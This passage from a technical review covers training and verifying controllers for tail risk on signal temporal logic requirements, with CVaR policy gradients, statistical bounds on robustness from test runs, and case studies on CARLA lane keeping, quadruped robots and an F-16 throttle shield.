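PPO, a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update, improved training with the tail gradient but didn't make it reliable. In a betting game with favourable odds, the policy trained with the plain tail gradient learned to bet nothing.

However, the theorem about the ideal cap is a poor guide to training. In this maze and a second one, setting the floor at the best policy's quantile gave worse results than setting it lower. Mead and colleagues suggest that a low cap makes the learner indifferent to route length at first, so it explores enough to find the longer route.

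CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below δ, so *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a second gradient that raises those quantiles. Because quantiles do allow a recursion from step to step, every episode contributes to this gradient. In a similar maze, with δ = 0.1 and only 20 episodes per update, the new method quickly settled on the safe route. Return capping, even with the exact cap, didn't find that route in all ten runs. On a simulated moon lander with a noisy reward for landing on the right, only the new method learned to land on the left almost every time. Luo and Delage have no proof that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary start, but the learner can fade it out during training and finish with the ordinary tail gradient.

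### Spreading the reward over the episode

In Bäuerle and Ott's method, the learner gets feedback only at the end, so it can't easily tell which actions caused a shortfall. Muni and colleagues instead penalize each step by the change in shortfall it causes. Without discounting, this is equivalent to the reward Mead and colleagues give at each step, which is the change in the capped total.

For an "always" formula, the reward at each step is the change in the margin's running minimum, which starts at the cap. In the factory robot's run past the wall, where the lowest margin was 0.3, a cap of 0.5 gives only one non-zero reward, −0.2 at second 2. An episode whose margin never falls below the cap earns zero reward throughout, so the learner gains nothing by adding clearance to runs that are already safe enough.

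Return capping uses this reward to train a neural network for a single, slowly moving cap. Muni and colleagues use it with the threshold kept in the state and the values stored on a grid, and learn policies for all risk levels in one run. Starting from any bounded value function, their update provably converges to the correct values, whereas the original update converges to zero everywhere.

### Learning the whole distribution

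Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of future reward for every state and action. The simplest way to use it for CVaR is to pick the action whose future reward has the highest CVaR, but this leaves out the reward already accumulated. After a headwind, the delivery drone would compare the worst 5% of outcomes for the second leg alone and choose the sheltered route, as in the nested method. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik (2022) showed that such learners can end up with a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested risk. Later distributional methods therefore add the accumulated reward to the state.

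Training on the tail can still help when conditions change. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) compares four-legged robot policies trained at five CVaR levels with one trained by ordinary PPO, in eight environments that differ from training. With drifting velocity readings or delays, the policy for δ = 0.05 had nearly twice the mean and twice the CVaR of the PPO policy. With changed friction or jitter, δ = 0.25 did best, and PPO did best in the two environments closest to training. Because no single level was best in every environment, the method selects among the policies while the robot is operating.

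### How little there is for STL

None of these experiments uses STL robustness as the score, and no published experiment appears to train a policy directly on the CVaR of that robustness. The learners of Jones and colleagues and the four alternatives that Meng and colleagues tested in 2025 all train on satisfaction or robustness without a tail measure. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* sets a minimum, which the designer has to tune, for the expected STL reward.

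Researchers apply tail measures only after training a controller. Lindemann and colleagues estimated the risk of four neural-network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane, for five STL requirements, but did not use the estimates to improve the controllers. Akella and colleagues also discuss the tail risk of temporal-logic requirements as part of verification. The closest method to training a policy on tail risk is the dynamic program by Chapman, Fauß and Smith, which finds a policy for "always" requirements when the model is known.

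For such requirements, return capping should be easy to try, since an existing learner for mean robustness needs only a different starting value for its running minimum. In STL, ρ = 0 is a natural floor for the cap. Without it, a cap set at the 5% quantile may be far below zero early in training, when most runs fail, and the policy would then get no credit for turning a moderate failure into a success. The floor is valid whenever the best policy for CVaR meets the requirement in at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs. If the task is too hard for that, the floor is above the ideal cap, and training may favour a policy that is not the best one for CVaR.

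## What measurements on trained controllers show

Researchers can score a trained controller by several summaries of robustness, regardless of the objective used to train it. Lindemann and colleagues did this for four neural networks that steer a simulated car. In one comparison, the controller with the higher mean robustness failed more than five times as often as the other.

### Four controllers on a double left turn

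The car drives through a double left turn at 20 km/h in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network controls only the steering angle. The main measurement is the cross-track error, the car's distance from the path it should follow. Each network drove the turn 1,000 times with random noise in the steering. The runs started up to 1 m to either side of the path and up to 0.4 radians off its direction.

Two of the networks learned to imitate an expert controller's steering. The other two learned control barrier functions from expert demonstrations. A barrier function is non-negative in a safe region, and the controller steers to keep the function non-negative. One network of each kind receives the car's full state. The second imitation network receives only three of the five state variables, and the second barrier network estimates the cross-track error from camera images.

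None of the four controllers was trained using ρ, so the comparison can show that two summaries rank the same controllers differently, but not what training on each summary would produce.

The first requirement is to stay within 2.25 m of the path for the whole turn. These are the results for the two full-state controllers, with ρ in metres.

| Measure | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
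| Successful runs | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| Lower bound on mean ρ | 0.248 | 0.375 |
| Lower bound on the 15% quantile | 0.168 | −0.135 |
| Lower bound on the 5% quantile | −0.462 | −1.125 |
| Lower bound on the 15% CVaR | −1.436 | −1.818 |

The barrier controller is ahead on the mean and behind on everything else. Lindemann and colleagues consider the imitation controller the better choice.

The bounds on the mean include an allowance of 0.18 m for sampling error, so the observed means were about 0.43 m for the imitation controller and 0.56 m for the barrier controller. Lindemann and colleagues clip ρ at −1.25 m, which limits how much a failed run can lower the mean. The average margin of successful runs was therefore at most 0.47 m for the imitation controller and at least 0.64 m for the barrier controller. The barrier controller follows the path more closely when it succeeds, which raises its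 mean by more than its extra failures lower it.

The 0.127 m difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance. The published intervals for the two means overlap, but they allow for any distribution between −1.25 m and 2.25 m. Given the observed means and success rates, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.05 m.

The next table gives the other four requirements, with the imitation controller first in each cell.

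| Requirement | Successful runs | Bound on mean ρ | Bound on 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m after the first 10 s | 97.5% / 100% | 0.254 / 0.810 | −0.462 / 0.794 |
| Within the first 5 s, begin a 5 s stretch within 1.25 m | 100% / 99.8% | 0.652 / 0.297 | 0.324 / −0.063 |
| After 10 s, correct any error above 1.25 m within 5 s, for at least 5 s | 70.3% / 97.4% | −0.127 / −0.129 | −0.248 / −0.055 |
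| After any error above 1.25 m, turn back towards the path within 2 s | 100% / 100% | 0.517 / 0.553 | 0.130 / 0.320 |

The first two rows show that the barrier controller never left the 2.25 m band after the first 10 seconds, so all 137 of its failures on the original requirement happened before then. The imitation controller settles better at the start, but each of its 25 failing runs was outside the band later in the turn. Switching from the imitation controller to the barrier controller after 10 seconds might work better than using either alone, though nobody has tested this.

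In the third row, the means are nearly equal, but the success rates differ by 27 percentage points. In the last row, the controllers' ranking depends on the risk level. The imitation controller has the better bound on the 10% quantile, 0.54 against 0.44, but the barrier controller has the better one on the 5% quantile. The requirement in this row also mixes distances with angles, so its ρ has no single unit.

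The 2024 survey by Akella and colleagues reprints most of these figures for the two full-state controllers, with one difference. For the last requirement, it gives the barrier controller's bound on the mean as 0.533 instead of 0.553, which doesn't change the order.

The two controllers with less information did poorly. On the original requirement, the imitation network succeeded in 0.5% of runs and the barrier network in 36.4%. On the requirement to correct large errors, the imitation network succeeded in 2.6% of runs and the barrier network in none. But the barrier network's failures were less severe, so it had the better bound on mean robustness, −1.054 against −1.226.

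### What 1,000 runs can support

The full-state imitation controller satisfied the first requirement in 97.5% of runs, so the 5% quantile of its robustness in the sample is positive. The published lower bound is −0.462 because it allows for sampling error.

Let F(x) be the true probability that ρ is at most x, and let F̂(x) be the observed share of such runs. For N independent runs, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality states that

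P(|F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε for some x) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²).

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single probability, but the DKW inequality covers every level x at once. Setting the right-hand side equal to c gives the margin that holds with confidence 1 − c:

ε = √(log(2/c) / (2N)).

With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.043, so the true share of runs below any level may be up to 4.3 percentage points higher than the observed share. To be sure that at most 5% of future runs fall below a level, a tester needs a level that only 0.7% of the observed runs fall below, which is the result of the eighth-worst run. The imitation controller failed 25 times, so its eighth-worst run is a failure and the bound is negative. Under this method, a controller passes only if at most 7 of its 1,000 runs fail.

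Lindemann and colleagues use 99% confidence, which raises ε to 0.0515. This exceeds the 5% tail, so their formula gives no finite bound. The published figures seem to be the most extreme values in the sample instead. The barrier controller failed the requirement to settle early in only 2 of 1,000 runs but has a bound of −0.063, which must be its worst or second-worst run.

A simpler calculation gives a different result for the imitation controller. A non-negative 5% quantile is the same as a 95% chance constraint, so only the number of failures matters. With 25 failures in 1,000 runs, the binomial distribution gives 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 4%, so the controller meets the constraint at the confidence level that Lindemann and colleagues chose. The DKW inequality would need about 4,240 runs with the same failure rate to show this, because it bounds the error at every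 level and the constraint involves only one.

CVaR is harder to bound because a few very bad runs can change it a lot. With 1,000 runs, Lindemann and colleagues subtract 1.53 m from the observed 15% CVaR to get their bound. Adding this back gives observed values of 0.09 m for the imitation controller and −0.29 m for the barrier controller, so the imitation controller's worst 150 runs still met the requirement on average. They call the bound very conservative and leave CVaR out for the other four requirements. By their formulas, separating the two controllers on CVaR would take about 98,000 runs of each.

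The DKW inequality gives a tighter bound here. In the worst case it allows, a fraction ε of all runs lies at the floor a = −1.25 m, and the worst observed runs fill the rest of the tail. Therefore

CVaR_δ(ρ) ≥ (ε·a + S) / δ,

where S is the sum of the worst fraction δ − ε of the observed values, divided by N. The published quantiles are enough to place this bound between −0.43 m and −0.40 m for the imitation controller, compared with the published −1.436 m.

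### The worst run as a bound

A tester can also use the worst observed run directly. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, prove that the lowest ρ among N independent runs is a lower bound on the δ-quantile with confidence at least

1 − (1 − δ)^N.

The bound follows from scenario optimisation, a theory of optimisation problems with randomly sampled constraints, but it also has a short direct proof. The bound is wrong only if all N runs land above the δ-quantile. Each run does so with probability at most 1 − δ, so all of them do with probability at most (1 − δ)^N.

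If no run fails, 59 runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that the satisfaction probability p is at least 0.95, and 299 runs are enough for 0.99. By the same argument, the published quantile bounds for CARLA still hold, because the worst of 1,000 runs is certainly low enough to bound the 5% quantile. But at 99% confidence, the worst or second-worst run already bounds the 0.5% to 0.7% quantile, so these figures compare controllers on much rarer events than the 5% label suggests.

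Akella, Ahmadi and Ames tested the bound on three known distributions with 5,000 samples at a time, and it held in all 360 trials, but it was loose. For a standard normal distribution, even the closest of 30 bounds on the 1% quantile was 0.78 standard deviations too cautious. A test that allows no failures also rejects many good controllers. With 299 runs, it has a 26% chance of rejecting a controller that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

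In *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, Akella and Ames (2022) tested on hardware whether a four-legged robot could keep its distance from four obstacles for 15 seconds. The robot stayed safe in all 50 runs, each with a randomly drawn starting position and obstacles. The later survey concludes with about 99.5% confidence that the robot succeeds with probability at least 90%, since 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005.

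Fifty safe, independent runs are enough to conclude with 99.9999% confidence only that the probability of failure in a run is at most 24%. Akella and Ames gave a failure probability of at most 0.19% at the same confidence, because they split each of their 50 runs into 150 steps and counted 7,500 samples. But steps from the same run are not independent, and a run is safe only if all of its steps are. A robot that failed in one run out of 20 on average would still complete 50 safe runs 8% of the time.

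A guarantee's scope also depends on how the tester draws the runs. Both studies randomize the starting conditions, so "90% of runs" means 90% over all starts. The failures could all come from runs that start in one corner of the room, where the robot might fail every time.

The test conditions must also match those the controller will meet in use. Akella and Ames tested a collision-avoidance controller for three small wheeled robots in a simulator, where 50,000 further runs gave a failure probability of about zero. On the real robots, one of the first 100 runs violated the minimum distance.

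This kind of test on hardware can't practically confirm very high reliability. The survey mentions industrial requirements of at most one failure in 10,000, a million or a billion runs. At 95% confidence, confirming the first requirement takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and confirming the second takes about 3 million.

### Conformal prediction on an F-16 engine

Conformal prediction's guarantee comes from ranking runs by ρ. If a new run comes from the same distribution as n earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so the probability that its ρ is lower than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1). After 19 runs, the next run's ρ is at least as high as the lowest of the 19 with probability at least 95%.

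The worst-run bound needed 59 runs, but it gives a stronger guarantee than the similarly worded conformal claim. For all but 5% of possible test sets, the worst-run bound holds for at least 95% of future runs. The conformal probability is an average over all possible test sets.

Researchers use conformal prediction with STL mostly during a run. A model forecasts the next states, and researchers measure its errors on held-out runs. If q is the (1 − δ)-quantile of those errors, with a small correction for the number of held-out samples, the interval from forecast − q to forecast + q contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. A monitor then computes the lowest robustness of any trajectory inside the intervals, and a shield can change the controller's action if that value is negative.

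*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* tests such a shield on a simulated F-16. A policy trained with PPO sets the throttle to hold a target airspeed, and the relative error must stay within a tolerance during the last seconds of a one-minute run. The training reward depends on the tracking error and the smoothness of the throttle, not on ρ. The study compares the policy alone, with a limit on how fast the throttle can change, and with the conformal shield, which has a lookahead of six 0.1 s steps.

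The study then tests the controllers under harder conditions without retraining them. Moderate stress limits the throttle and adds delay or noise. Strong stress also changes the aerodynamic model and shifts the target speed mid-run. Each cell of the table gives the success rate over 20 runs, followed by mean ρ.

| Conditions | Tolerance | Policy alone | Throttle rate limit | Conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
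| Nominal | 5% | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 | 100%, 0.044 |
| Mild stress | 4% | 100%, 0.030 | 100%, 0.032 | 100%, 0.032 |
| Moderate stress | 3% | 90%, 0.016 | 95%, 0.021 | 100%, 0.020 |
| Strong stress | 2% | 60%, 0.006 | 75%, 0.017 | 95%, 0.017 |

Under strong stress, the shielded policy succeeded in 19 runs, compared with 12 for the policy alone, which is fairly good evidence that the shield helps. The shield also slows the response. When the target speed drops from 500 to 450 ft/s in otherwise nominal conditions, the airspeed takes 6.3 seconds to settle with the shield and 2.3 seconds without it.

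The study cites the equal means of 0.017 under strong stress as a case where mean robustness doesn't show a difference in reliability. However, the mean and success rate reported for the rate limit can't both be correct as defined. With a tolerance of 2%, no run can have a ρ above 0.02, so at a success rate of 75% the mean can be at most 0.015.

The conformal guarantee also does not explain the 95% success rate. The shield uses δ = 0.30, so each forecast interval is meant to contain the true airspeed only 70% of the time. If errors at different steps were independent, all six intervals in the look-ahead would contain the true airspeed about 12% of the time.

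Even the 70% applies only under the nominal conditions of the calibration runs. Noise, delay and a different aerodynamic model make the forecasts worse, so the interval may be too narrow when the shield is most needed. The shield also causes a shift of its own, because the calibration data come from the policy acting alone and the shield chooses other throttle settings.

A wider interval can compensate for a shift of known size. If the probability of any event differs by at most η between calibration and deployment, the interval's coverage falls by at most η. To keep δ = 0.05 in deployment when η = 0.03, an engineer can calibrate for δ = 0.02. The F-16 study describes a correction of this kind as optional and doesn't report a value for η. That value is hard to know before deployment, and if η is larger than δ, no finite interval is guaranteed to be wide enough.

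### Where the order reverses

The table below lists published comparisons in which one controller has the higher success rate and the other has the higher mean robustness. The CARLA means are the published bounds without the allowance for sampling error. The last row comes from Wang and colleagues' grid-world experiments.

| Task | Higher success rate | Higher mean ρ | Runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
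| CARLA, stay within 2.25 m | Imitation: 97.5%, mean 0.43 | Barrier: 86.3%, mean 0.56 | 1,000 |
| CARLA, correct large errors, full state | Barrier: 97.4%, mean 0.051 | Imitation: 70.3%, mean 0.053 | 1,000 |
| CARLA, correct large errors, less information | Imitation: 2.6%, mean −1.05 | Barrier: 0%, mean −0.87 | 1,000 |
| F-16, moderate stress | Conformal shield: 100%, mean 0.020 | Rate limit: 95%, mean 0.021 | 20 |
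| Grid, reach a region | Trained on p: 96.7%, mean 0.994 | Trained on ρ: 95.7%, mean 1.274 | 1,000 |

Only the first and third rows are clear reversals. In the second row, the means differ by 2 mm, which is a tie. The reversal in the fourth row depends on a single run out of 20. The last row is the only one that compares policies optimized for the two objectives, but the gap in success rate is about the size of its standard error.

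Both clear cases come from the same study, which trained only one network per method, so the variation between training runs is unknown, as in the grid-world studies. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) trains six policies per method from different random seeds, tests them all on the same 1,000 starting conditions, and reports the spread between seeds. However, it measures only the success rate, so it can't show a reversal.

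Bozkurt and colleagues use mean robustness only for evaluation. They report both measures for each policy, and the two mostly agree.

Published success rates can also measure something other than the satisfaction probability p. Meng and colleagues scored the competing methods on the best of ten attempts. Under that scoring, a policy that succeeds in 30% of single runs would score 97% if its attempts are independent.

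*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents software that makes it easier to report robustness alongside success. The software computes ρ during test runs in nine simulation environments, including several standard benchmarks for learned robot policies. In the paper's example, a robot arm has to put a bowl in a drawer and close it. The benchmark records whether the task succeeded, and the software can also check that contact forces stay below 140 N and that the wrist motors stay within their torque limits.

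Mensah and Kress-Gazit argue that success rates can mislead too, because they depend on thresholds that the benchmark's designers chose, such as how close an object must be to its target. They also cite experiments by Snyder and colleagues in which comparing policies took fewer test runs with partial-credit scores than with yes-or-no scores. But partial-credit scores are compared by their averages, and in the first CARLA case the controller with the better average leaves its lane more often, so comparing averages in fewer runs would still have favoured it.
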